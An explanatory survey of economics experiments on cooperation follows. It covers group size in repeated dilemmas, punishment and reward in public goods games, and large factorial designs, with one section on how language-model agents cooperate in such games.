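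Each participant played 21 games, in groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The experimenters kept each group together for a whole game and reshuffled the groups after it. Games had no separate rounds, so players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. The screen showed the share of cooperators but not who they were.

Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% of the time in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. With experience, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven, but it didn't rise in larger groups. Groups of four or more almost never reached full cooperation, and within the first minute they lost nearly all the cooperation they had. In 2004, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler used the phrase "two are few and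 four are many" to sum up a similar break between small and larger groups in market experiments.

Since the threshold was constant, it can't explain the decline. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute it to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players don't know which strategy the others will choose. The condition that the previous section gave for four players extends to any number in the basic version of this game. If each of the others plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects, starting with cooperation is worthwhile if

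p^(N−1) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

The computer recorded moves every tenth of a second, so δ was about 0.998 per step. The table shows the lowest p that satisfies the condition, and how quickly the chance of full cooperation shrinks even when each of the other players is quite likely to cooperate.

| Group size | Lowest p at which cooperating pays | Chance that all the others cooperate if p is 80% |
|---|---|---|
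| 2 | 0.2% | 80% |
| 3 | 4% | 64% |
| 4 | 12% | 51% |
| 6 | 28% | 33% |
| 9 | 45% | 17% |

The calculation correctly predicts whether cooperation rises or falls, but it is less useful for predicting the level of cooperation. In a group of four, cooperating is worthwhile for a player if each of the others has at least a 12% chance of cooperating, yet these groups hardly ever managed to cooperate. Real players may react more slowly or be less patient than the calculation assumes.

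The design doesn't hold the force of retaliation constant, which allows another explanation. When one player stops cooperating, a defector's earnings fall from 18 to 10 in a pair but only from 18 to 17 in a group of nine. With one defector in the group of nine, the cooperators still earn 13 each, compared with 10 if everyone defected, so they have reason to tolerate the defection. Larger groups may have cooperated less because players doubted one another from the start, or because nobody could retaliate effectively alone. The experiment rules out the threshold as the cause but doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

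Cooperation was lower when a lone cooperator earned only 2, or when a lone defector earned 22. With the payoff of 22, the effect of group size was too small to distinguish from zero, probably because even small groups cooperated little. An experimenter who makes defection very tempting could therefore miss a group-size effect.

In separate sessions, participants could choose any level of cooperation with a slider. Cooperation was far lower than with two moves, and only a few pairs came close to full cooperation. The slider let players start with a small contribution and increase it if others followed, but too few were willing to raise their level first. The standard public goods game also lets players choose an amount, so its results may not apply to a game with two moves, or vice versa.

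Marta Boczoń, Emanuel Vespa, Taylor Weidman and Alistair Wilson (2025) ran similar experiments with groups of 2, 4 and 10. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, Boczoń and her coauthors also found that strategic uncertainty matters in larger groups, and that letting players communicate helped overcome it. In Boczoń and her coauthors' game, a player benefits from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperate, so a single defector does more damage.

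They also considered players who expect all the others to act alike. If the others will either all cooperate or all defect, a single probability covers the whole group and its size no longer matters. This assumption could fit copies of one language model better than it fits strangers, although a researcher would have to check whether the copies behave alike.

In an earlier experiment with groups of two to five people, Jelena Grujić and colleagues (2012) also found a difference between pairs and larger groups. After an initial decline, cooperation recovered only in pairs. A player's next move depended on their own last move as well as on how many others had cooperated. Researchers who analyze only the others' moves could therefore mistake a player's habit for a reaction to the other players.

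### Language models in groups

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three agents play a public goods game for ten rounds, knowing in advance which round would be the last. Each agent could contribute 10 points or keep them, and the multiplier was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all from 2024. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% in most conditions and declined over the game. All three models cooperated more when the multiplier was higher.

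Huynh and colleagues consider the effect of the multiplier consistent with game theory. But game theory predicts that selfish players who know which round is last will contribute nothing at any of the three multipliers. A simpler explanation is that players lose less by contributing when the multiplier is higher. A player who contributes 10 points loses a net 6.3 points at a multiplier of 1.1, 3.3 at 2.0 and only 0.3 at 2.9.

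The agents in a group increasingly made the same move, and by the last rounds this was mostly defection. That would happen if they retaliated against free riders or if they all anticipated the end of the game. Some agents had instructions to be selfish, and those agents contributed at most about 2% of the time. In a group of three, a selfish agent gives the other two a reason to stop contributing, but a researcher needs to compare groups with and without one to show that this is why they stopped.

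Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups. In one simulation, each of 512 users had an AI assistant. The assistant followed a strategy written by a model that had been told to serve either the group or that user. Users tended to copy the model and instruction chosen by those who earned more. In the public goods game, groups of four achieved 65% of the possible gain from cooperation after 2,000 generations, while groups of 64 achieved 4%.

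This simulation kept the multiplier at 2, so the return per head fell from 0.5 in groups of four to 0.03 in groups of 64. A player who contributed a point made a net loss of half a point in the small groups and almost a whole point in the large ones. The result suggests that cooperation can be difficult in large groups that share a fixed benefit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having more players. The result is also partly due to imitation. Small groups sometimes consisted entirely of cooperative strategies by chance, and other players copied those strategies because they earned a lot.

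*CoopEval* comes closer to a controlled comparison. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They ran every possible combination of models three times. The agents read that the game had an 80% chance of continuing, and they saw the moves of the last three rounds. Every repeated game actually ran for 15 rounds, and the researchers gave later rounds less weight when they averaged the payoffs. This kept games from stopping early, as most games with a random end do.

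The table shows the agents' average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price, and the seller with the lower price wins a bonus.

| Game | Players | Single round | Same partners | Changing partners, simple record | Changing partners, extended record |
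|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Trust game | 2 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 2 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Public goods game | 3 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Average | | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game are particularly useful to compare because, on this scale, their payoffs are identical to those of Martínez-Martínez and Normann's basic game with two and three players, respectively. Both have a threshold of 0.5, and in both the score is also the rate of cooperation, weighted toward early rounds. With the same partners throughout, the models therefore cooperated 77% of the time in pairs and 33% in groups of three.

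Strategic uncertainty predicts less cooperation in the group of three than in the pair. For cooperation to be worthwhile at δ = 0.8, an agent must think there is at least a 25% chance that its partner will cooperate in the pair, but at least a 50% chance for each partner in the group of three. The number of players wasn't the only difference, though, because the prompt listed all the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but gave a formula for the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues also suspect that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or common in their training data. The low score in the traveler's dilemma shows that a two-player game can also be difficult for these models.

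The mix of models also contributed to the low score. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, and with fixed partners, the average payoff in the public goods game rose from 0.33 to 0.99. So some of these models can sustain almost full cooperation in groups of three when they mostly meet one another. In the original mix, many groups included an agent that defected often, and the others could respond only by withholding cooperation from the whole group.

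Retaliation is also harder to interpret because the agents stated a probability for each move and a program then drew the move at random. If all three agents set a 90% probability of cooperating, at least one of them still defects in about 27% of rounds. The other agents see the defection but not the probability behind it.

### Changing partners

In the last two conditions of the table, agents met new partners in every round. An agent can't retaliate against a partner it won't meet again, so future partners can punish a defection only if they know about it. Tewolde and colleagues gave the agents one of two kinds of record. The simple record showed each partner's own recent games. The extended record also showed the earlier games of the agents that partner had played, and so on.

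In theory, the extended record should be more useful. Suppose Ann defects against Bob because Bob has defected before, and Carol meets Ann next. If Carol sees only that Ann defected, she may punish Ann. Carol can treat Ann's defection as justified if she also knows Bob's history. Without this information, players who punish defectors damage their own reputations, so players are tempted to become second-order free riders, who cooperate with everyone and leave punishment to others.

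The models nevertheless did slightly worse with the extended record, scoring 0.23 compared with 0.32. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra information may have become clutter, and that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting it. In their written reasoning, the agents expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions far more often than in the other conditions. Tewolde cautions that the experiment compares particular implementations, so a clearer summary of each agent's past might work better. Agents did best overall under two arrangements that don't depend on retaliation. They scored 0.70 when they could delegate their move to a mediator and 0.80 when they could sign contracts with payments for particular moves.

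In the first round of the public goods game with changing partners, when agents had no history to go on, the models other than Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time. If half of all agents defect in round 1, an agent in a group of three has a 25% chance of being grouped in round 2 with two partners who both cooperated. As the first section reported, the agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Together, these two tendencies are enough to fill the records with defections.

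The high rate of defection against known defectors is weaker evidence of punishment than it seems, because an agent might have defected against a stranger too. In the public goods game, the ranges of defection rates against strangers and against known defectors overlap.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9) and the number of visible rounds (two, three or four), but only in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. With fixed partners, the scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 without a clear trend. With changing partners and the simple record, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. For both kinds of record, scores were highest when only two rounds were visible.

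All three values of δ are above the game's threshold of 0.5, so the flat result with fixed partners doesn't show that the models ignore the future. We also can't tell from these two-player games how δ would affect the models in a group.

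## The means of punishing and rewarding

Withholding cooperation hurts the whole group, so experimenters often give players ways to punish or reward individuals. These methods differ in what a player gives up to use them and in what researchers can learn about the player from that choice.

The table applies six options to the earlier example, in which three contributors earn 24 tokens each and a free rider earns 44. It assumes that a token spent on punishment removes three from the target, that a token spent on a reward adds three, and that a player who leaves the group keeps 20 tokens.

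| Option | What the player pays | What happens to the target | What the move can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld cooperation | Nothing; the player gains 12 | Loses 8, as does each remaining contributor | Little, because a selfish player would do the same |
| Punishment stage | 1 token per point | Loses 3 per point | Willingness to pay to harm a chosen player |
| Reward stage | 1 token per point | Gains 3 per point | Willingness to pay to help a chosen player |
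| Both stages | 1 token per point either way | Loses or gains 3 | Which of the two the player prefers |
| Leaving the group | 4 tokens | Loses 8, as does each remaining contributor | Willingness to give up earnings to get away from the free rider |
| Choosing a group with or without sanctions | Depends on who else joins | Loses the contributors who go elsewhere | What the player expects from each kind of group |

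Withholding and leaving hurt the free rider equally, but a player ends up with 36 tokens by withholding and only 20 by leaving. Leaving is therefore better evidence that the player objects to the free riding.

Some experimenters let the group expel a member instead. If each token in the pot still returns 0.4 to every remaining player, the three contributors keep earning 24 after an expulsion, while the free rider's earnings fall from 44 to 20. Since expulsion is free, it doesn't measure willingness to pay to punish, and even selfish players can use it as a threat. Fehr and Gächter cite a 1989 model by David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen in which selfish players who can expel defectors cooperate in every round of a fixed-length game except the last.

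Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose in each of 30 rounds between a group with sanctions and one without. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first, and over 90% did by the end. The choice shows where people expect to do well, but someone may join a group with sanctions hoping others will do the punishing.

### The arithmetic of a punishment stage

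Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the free rider, so the other players have to spend 4 tokens between them to cancel the free rider's gain of 12, and a fifth to make free riding a losing choice. Partial free riding takes fewer tokens to deter. A player gains 0.6 for each token held back, so someone who contributes 10 tokens instead of 20 gains 6, and 2 tokens of punishment cancel that.

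Suppose contributor A pays the whole 4 tokens, and the free rider responds by contributing everything in the next round.

| | A | B and C, each | Free rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 if nobody punishes | 24 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Round 1 if A spends 4 tokens | 20 | 24 | 32 | 100 |
| Round 2 if everyone contributes | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 |

Compared with letting the free riding continue, A loses 4 tokens in round 1 and gains 8 in round 2. B and C gain the same 8 without paying for the punishment, so punishment is itself a kind of public good, and B and C are second-order free riders. A would also have preferred to let B or C pay, and if all three reason this way, nobody punishes.

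The calculation depends on the free rider contributing in a later round, so it doesn't apply to the last round. For the group, punishment destroys 16 tokens (4 from A and 12 from the free rider) and adds 12 in each later round of full cooperation, so the group needs two such rounds to come out ahead.

A researcher should be careful about calling B and C unwilling to punish, because the players usually choose their punishments at the same time and B may have held back because it expected A to punish. Choosing at the same time can also lead to more punishment than any player intended. If all three contributors spend 4 tokens each, the free rider loses 36 tokens, three times the penalty each of them intended, and is left with 8.

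The amount players spend on punishment can hint at their motives. Four or five tokens are enough to deter a selfish free rider, but contributors who want the free rider to earn no more than they do must spend 7.5 between them, which leaves everyone with 21.5. Spending well above 5 tokens therefore suggests anger or a dislike of unequal earnings, although players who can't coordinate may also overshoot by accident. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, which uses several games to separate such motives, describes the question of why people punish as still hotly contested.

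### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

Fehr and Gächter's first experiment used a more complicated punishment rule than the 1-to-3 ratio. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round, and the punisher paid 1 token for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three, and 30 for ten. A point therefore took 4.4 tokens from a free rider who had earned 44, but 2.4 from a contributor who had earned 24. Three contributors could cancel the free rider's gain by assigning one point each, at a total cost of 3 tokens.

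The experiment had 112 participants. Forty of them, the "partners", stayed in the same groups of four, and the other 72, the "strangers", changed groups at random every round. Everyone played ten rounds with the punishment stage and ten without it, in an order that varied by session. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
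|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

All ten partner groups contributed more with punishment than without. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of partners contributed everything, whereas 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it.

Participants mostly punished people who had contributed less than the rest of their group, and they punished larger shortfalls more heavily. Among partners, someone who fell 14 to 20 tokens short received 6.8 punishment points on average, while people who contributed more than the average received few. In 89% of the 125 cases where partners were punished after contributing less than all their tokens, they contributed more in the next round. This probably overstates the effect of punishment, because people who have just given unusually little would often give more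 next time anyway.

The switch between conditions is better evidence for deterrence. Contributions jumped as soon as the punishment stage appeared and dropped as soon as it disappeared, so participants were responding to the prospect of punishment as well as to actual penalties.

The strangers had little to gain from reforming a free rider they would probably never meet again. To rule out that chance, Fehr and Gächter ran two further sessions of 24 people each, in which nobody met the same person twice. These participants punished low contributors about as heavily as the strangers had, and some punished even in the final round. In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published a second, similar experiment, with six rounds of each condition and a simpler price of 1 token to remove 3. They called the behaviour "altruistic punishment" because the punisher pays and only strangers can benefit.

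The label describes the consequences of the move, not necessarily its motive. In a separate questionnaire, Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 francs while the rest of the group contributed 14 to 18. The median anger rating was 6 out of 7, compared with 4 when the others had contributed only 3 to 7 francs. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* describes a more direct test, in which the targets did not learn of their punishment until the end of the session. People still paid to punish, although the penalty could not change the targets' behaviour in time to help later partners. This counts against the idea that people punish only to improve others' behaviour, and fits the view that they want free riders to suffer for what they did.

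### People who punish contributors

The early results came from a few rich countries. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. Participants saw what each member had contributed but not who had punished them.

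People in all 16 cities punished free riders with fairly similar severity. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston, but in some other cities, including Muscat and Athens, participants punished these contributors about as harshly as they punished free riders. The table shows average contributions in six of the cities.

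| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the punishment stage made no statistically significant difference to contributions. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging.

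Antisocial punishment probably caused some of the loss of cooperation, since people have less reason to contribute if they expect to be punished either way. But causation may also run in the other direction, because cities with more antisocial punishment already had lower contributions in round 1, before anyone had punished anyone. The definition also contributes to the correlation, because every act of punishment counts as antisocial in a group where nobody contributes.

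Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely motive for antisocial punishment. In the pooled data, people who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, although the pattern was clear in only seven of the cities. Punishers were anonymous, so anyone seeking revenge could only guess that the high contributors were responsible. Some participants may instead have wanted to earn more than everyone else, and others may have punished an equal contributor to push the whole group to contribute more. A researcher who counts all punishment as a response to defection would misread these cases.

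The form of the game also matters. In experiments in Southern Europe, *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* found that punishment raised contributions only slightly in the standard game, where antisocial punishment was common. In a second game, where the return was not proportional to the total contributed, antisocial punishment was rare and contributions reached 95% of the endowment.

### Punishment that the target can answer

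In most of these experiments, punished players could not retaliate against a known punisher. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) added a second stage in which they could punish their punishers. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a game with no punishment.

*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether a longer game would solve the problem. In Melbourne, 120 students played 30 rounds in groups of four, with ten groups in each of three conditions. The first condition had no punishment. In the second, players could punish once per round and got new identification numbers every round so that they couldn't track one another. In the third, players kept their numbers, saw who had punished whom, and went through further punishment stages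 for as long as anyone wanted to continue. The punishment rate was 1 to 3 in both the second and third conditions.

| Condition | Average contribution, all rounds | Average earnings, rounds 1 to 15 | Average earnings, rounds 16 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous punishment stage | 13.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Open punishment with replies | 12.6 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

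Both kinds of punishment raised contributions by a similar amount, but in the second half only the groups with anonymous punishment earned significantly more than the unpunished groups. With open punishment, some players got into feuds, and spending on punishment did not decline.

The third condition showed who had punished whom and allowed replies, while the second did neither, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Earnings in the two punishment conditions also did not differ significantly (p = 0.33 for the second half), which is unsurprising with ten groups in each. The results give good reason to doubt that punishment raises earnings when people can reply to it, but they do not establish how much earnings fall.

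Further punishment stages may also help, since they let players punish second-order free riders and people who punish contributors. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2004) calls this a partial solution, and adds that the same opportunities reveal people's deep-seated tendency to retaliate.

### Rewards

*Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) compared punishment with reward. Its 192 participants played the standard public goods game in fixed groups of four for 50 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Sixteen groups played only that game. The others had a second stage in which players could punish (ten groups), reward (eleven) or do either (eleven). Players kept the same identities throughout, so they could return a favour or retaliate.

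Contributions declined in the groups without a second stage, stayed high in the groups that could only punish, and rose in both conditions with rewards. The groups that could reward also earned more than those that could only punish. Earlier experiments had found rewards largely ineffective. Rand and colleagues attribute this to designs that shuffled identities between rounds, which prevented players from building relationships.

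The higher earnings came partly from the design, because every reward added money to the game. Earnings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of second stage when measured as a share of the maximum each condition allowed. Rewards would have a smaller advantage over punishment if they only moved money from one person to another.

Rewards are also hard to interpret. If each token spent on a reward gives the recipient three, two players who give each other one token every round each gain two per round, regardless of what they put into the pot. A steady exchange of rewards could therefore be a private trade. A player who withholds the token saves one and deprives the partner of three, so a reward stage also lets players punish without losing anything at first. A researcher needs to check whether players reward high contributors more than low contributors, and whether they do so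 even when the recipient has not rewarded them before.

In the condition with both options, groups that were more likely to reward average or above-average contributors contributed more. A group's tendency to punish low contributors was not detectably related to its contributions. Rand and colleagues conclude that rewards work better than punishment in repeated games. Their comparison between conditions was randomised, but the link between rewarding and contributing is a correlation among eleven groups that developed their own habits. Groups with friendlier members may have both rewarded and contributed more.

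Players give up some of their payoff to punish only while others defect, but they have to keep giving it up to reward others for as long as the cooperation lasts. A fully cooperative group in a game with a punishment stage may therefore leave no record of punishment, even if every member would punish a defector immediately.

### Whether punishment pays

Researchers on both sides of this dispute accept that many people punish and that punishment usually raises contributions. They disagree about whether the extra cooperation is worth the cost.

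Dreber, Rand and colleagues argue against costly punishment in *Winners don't punish*. Their 104 participants played 1,230 repeated games in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each round. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the session. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner and gave it to the player. In half the sessions, players could also punish, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the partner.

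With the option to punish, cooperation rose from 21% to 52% of moves when cooperating gave the partner 2 units, and from 43% to 60% when it gave 3. Average earnings did not change significantly in either case. The players who punished most tended to earn least, and in the 2-unit sessions, the five highest earners never punished. The most successful players generally answered defection with defection.

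Dreber and colleagues checked whether punishers earned less only because they had met more defectors. They found that people who were more likely to punish after a given defection still earned less. They also argue that their setting is more realistic than the usual one, because most real interactions are repeated and people who are punished can retaliate.

Two features of the design favour their conclusion. In a pair, withholding cooperation already targets the defector, so costly punishment can add less than in a group of four. Punishing also replaced the player's ordinary move that round, so compared with defecting, it cost the player 2 units and the partner only 3, a much worse rate than 1 to 4.

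Another possible explanation for the finding about winners is that the highest earners were second-order free riders. They never punished, but they profited from their partners' fear of punishment, which other players had created at their own expense. This would explain why punishers did badly, but punishment still would not have benefited the group, since average earnings did not rise.

The main opposing evidence comes from Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008), who compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis report that in the longer game, players in fixed groups could punish anonymously once per round, and that groups with punishment contributed and earned more than groups without it. Ten rounds were too few for the benefits of punishment to outweigh its costs. In an interview reported in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter said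 that punishment in the long game worked as a threat that players rarely had to carry out.

Fehr and Gächter's first experiment shows the same development on a smaller scale. In round 1, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. With punishment, partners earned more from round 4 and strangers from round 9, and in round 10 the gains were about 20% and 10%. A ten-round average combines the early losses with the later gains, so whether punishment appears to raise earnings depends on how many rounds are played. The last round of a long game can also be misleading. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that average earnings fell sharply in round 50, as players took their last chance to free ride or to punish without consequences.

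Even after 30 rounds, Engelmann and Nikiforakis found no clear gain from punishment when players could punish back. But in the second half of Rand and colleagues' 50-round game, groups whose second stage allowed only punishment earned more than groups with no second stage, although players could recognise one another and take revenge in the next round. The longer game may explain the difference between the studies, or having only one punishment stage per round may have kept quarrels from escalating. The difference could also be chance, since each condition had about ten groups.

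Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) raise another objection to the long-run argument. Most experimenters give players a fresh endowment every round, so punishment never reduces what the group can contribute later. If a hunter injures a lazy companion, both may be weaker the next day and the whole band may catch less. Losses that carry over could cancel the benefits of a longer game.

The experiments suggest that punishment is most likely to raise earnings when the game is long, the punishers are anonymous and few people punish contributors. No general answer seems possible. Alsobay and colleagues sampled 360 combinations of design features and found that the effects on earnings ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

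### Price, anonymity and the chance of detection

The strength of punishment determines how many players have to take part. If each token spent on punishment removes one token from the target, canceling a lone free rider's gain takes 12 tokens, and three contributors who share that cost end up with 20 each, the same as if nobody had contributed. If each token removes four, canceling the gain takes only 3 tokens. Players who don't punish at the 1 to 1 rate may consider it a waste of money, so an experimenter who wants to measure willingness to punish should offer several prices and see how much punishment players buy at each.

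Punishment means something different when it is free or profitable for the punisher. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* includes an experiment with 950 people in which one person could keep $20 or split it equally with another, and a third could then take $5 or $10 from the first. Some of the third parties received a bonus for punishing, which undermined cooperation. A likely reason is that when the punisher profits, the target can no longer infer from a penalty that they did anything wrong, and may expect one whatever they do.

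Hiding the punisher's identity prevents direct revenge and makes willingness to punish easier to observe. But it also removes a reason people have for restraint outside the laboratory, so the results may overstate how often they would punish a colleague or neighbour. If players can be identified from round to round, punishment in round 6 may be revenge for punishment in round 5 rather than a response to anyone's contribution.

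Experimenters can also make detection uncertain. To cancel a gain of 12 tokens on average, a fine has to be 12 tokens if detection is certain, 24 if the chance is 50%, and 120 if it is 10%. A player who cares only about average earnings would treat these three schemes alike, while a player who dislikes risk would fear the rare, large fine most. *Deterrence or Punishment?* (2026) compared three such schemes with equal expected punishment in a repeated public goods game, along with a condition without punishment. All three schemes increased cooperation, but the one with a medium chance of detection and a medium fine worked best. Neither kind of player would respond most to the medium scheme. Perhaps people dismiss a small chance of being caught and consider a small fine worth paying.

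The experiment also found that the schemes worked mainly by deterring people in advance, and less through actual penalties. The number of punishments in a record is therefore a poor measure of how much punishment matters to the players, since an effective threat leaves few defections to punish.

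## How far the result depends on the design

Experiments on punishment usually differ in several ways. Fehr and Gächter's groups had four members and ten rounds, Dreber and colleagues' pairs played games of random length, and Engelmann and Nikiforakis let some players answer punishment with more punishment. When such experiments disagree about whether punishment pays, nobody can tell which difference is responsible. More than 2,500 papers deal with punishment in public goods games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), but they have not settled when punishment makes groups better off.

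### The case against varying one feature at a time

In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual way of designing experiments, in which a researcher varies one feature, such as the availability of punishment, and keeps the payoffs, the number of rounds and everything else fixed. This works if a theory shows that the fixed features don't matter, but theories of social behaviour are rarely precise enough to show this. Almaatouq and colleagues propose that researchers first define a design space, whose dimensions are all the features of the game and the participants that might matter. Each experiment is then one point in that space, and researchers can sample many points.

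Suppose longer games make punishment more profitable only if players can talk. A researcher who compares 10-round and 30-round games without chat will find that length makes no difference, while one who allows chat will find that it does. Their papers will appear to contradict each other, even though both are right about their own game.

Varying several features in the same experiment also makes better use of the participants, a point that *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018) traces to the statistician Ronald Fisher. If half of 300 groups can chat and, independently, half play a long game, all 300 groups count towards both comparisons. Splitting the same groups between two separate experiments would leave only 150 for each comparison and would not show how the two features combine.

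### Fourteen features at once

Alsobay and colleagues, whose results *Science* published in April 2026, varied 14 features of the public goods game.

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Number of players | 2 to 20 |
| Number of rounds | 1 to 30 |
| Contributions | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Where the endowment starts | With the player (opt-in) or in the pot (opt-out) |
| Return per head | 0.06 to 0.7 |
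| Chat | On or off |
| Other players' earnings | Visible or hidden |
| Names of those who punish or reward | Visible or hidden |
| Total number of rounds | Known or unknown |
| Punishment | On or off |
| Price of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 tokens |
| Tokens removed per token spent on punishment | 1 to 4 |
| Reward | On or off |
| Tokens given per token spent on reward | 0.5 to 1.5 |

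In every round, players received 20 tokens, made their contributions, and saw what each of the others had contributed. They could then punish or reward if the rules allowed it. Defections were therefore always visible, even in games that hid earnings.

Alsobay and colleagues tested each setting with a pair of games that were identical except that only one allowed punishment. The effect of punishment is the difference between the two. Even if each of the other 13 features had only two values, there would be 8,192 possible pairs, so they had to choose a sample.

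Alsobay and colleagues chose the first wave's settings with a Sobol sequence, a method that spreads points more evenly over a space than random draws do. This wave covered 320 conditions, generally with one group each, and left 335 usable games with 3,618 participants. A single group provides little information about its own condition, but covering many conditions makes it easier to detect how features combine. For the second wave, they drew 20 new settings at random and ran each with and without punishment, which made 40 conditions. Each condition had 8 to 12 usable groups, for a total of 417 groups and 3,482 participants. They registered these conditions and the sample size in advance, so the second wave could test patterns from the first.

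Across both waves, the 7,100 participants made 147,618 decisions: 102,343 contributions, 15,471 punishments and 29,804 rewards.

### Normalised efficiency

Groups with a high multiplier earn more than groups with a low one even if they cooperate equally. To compare them, Alsobay and colleagues used normalised efficiency, which places a group's earnings between two benchmarks:

normalised efficiency = (actual earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

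Both benchmarks assume that nobody punishes or rewards. In Fehr and Gächter's game, the benchmarks are 80 and 128 tokens per round. A group with three full contributors and one free rider earns 116, so it scores (116 − 80)/48 = 0.75. If one contributor spends 4 tokens to take 12 from the free rider, the group earns 100 and scores 0.42 for that round. Heavy punishment can push the score below 0, and rewards can push it above 1. In one game, 15 players agreed in the chat to spend all their tokens on rewarding one another, and reached an efficiency of 27. Alsobay and colleagues excluded that game as an outlier.

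Without punishment or rewards, normalised efficiency equals the share of the endowment that players contribute. The main result of the first wave was that punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered normalised efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. The gap between the two measures was 0.02 without punishment and 0.17 with it, so penalties and the cost of imposing them used up roughly 15% of the possible gain from cooperation, about twice what the higher contributions added.

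The high starting level of contributions helps explain why punishment did so poorly. Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups contributed only 38% of their tokens without punishment, so they had much more to gain from deterring free riders.

### How much the effect varied

The averages combine settings with very different results. Most conditions in the first wave had only one group, so Alsobay and colleagues sorted similar settings into 20 clusters to estimate effects. In the second wave, they could estimate the effect for each setting directly.

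| | Without punishment | With punishment | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, average | 0.71 | 0.63 | −11% |
| First wave, cluster with the largest loss | 0.78 | 0.44 | −44% |
| First wave, cluster with the largest gain | 0.56 | 0.80 | +43% |
| Second wave, average | 0.72 | 0.68 | −5.5% |
| Second wave, setting with the largest loss | 0.72 | 0.40 | −44% |
| Second wave, setting with the largest gain | 0.63 | 0.81 | +29% |

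The widely quoted range from a 44% loss to a 43% gain probably overstates the true differences. The first-wave cluster with the largest loss contained 13 games, and its estimated effect of −0.34 has a standard error of 0.22, so the true effect could easily be zero. Only two of the 20 clusters had an effect more than two standard errors from zero. The second wave is more reliable, but the highest and lowest of its 20 estimates, each based on about 20 groups, will also partly reflect chance.

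The evidence that the effect varies at all is stronger. Permutation tests, which reshuffle the groups between the two versions of the game, rejected a uniform effect in both waves (p < 0.01). Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between settings account for 34% of the variation in the first wave's estimates and 37% in the second's, and that chance accounts for the rest.

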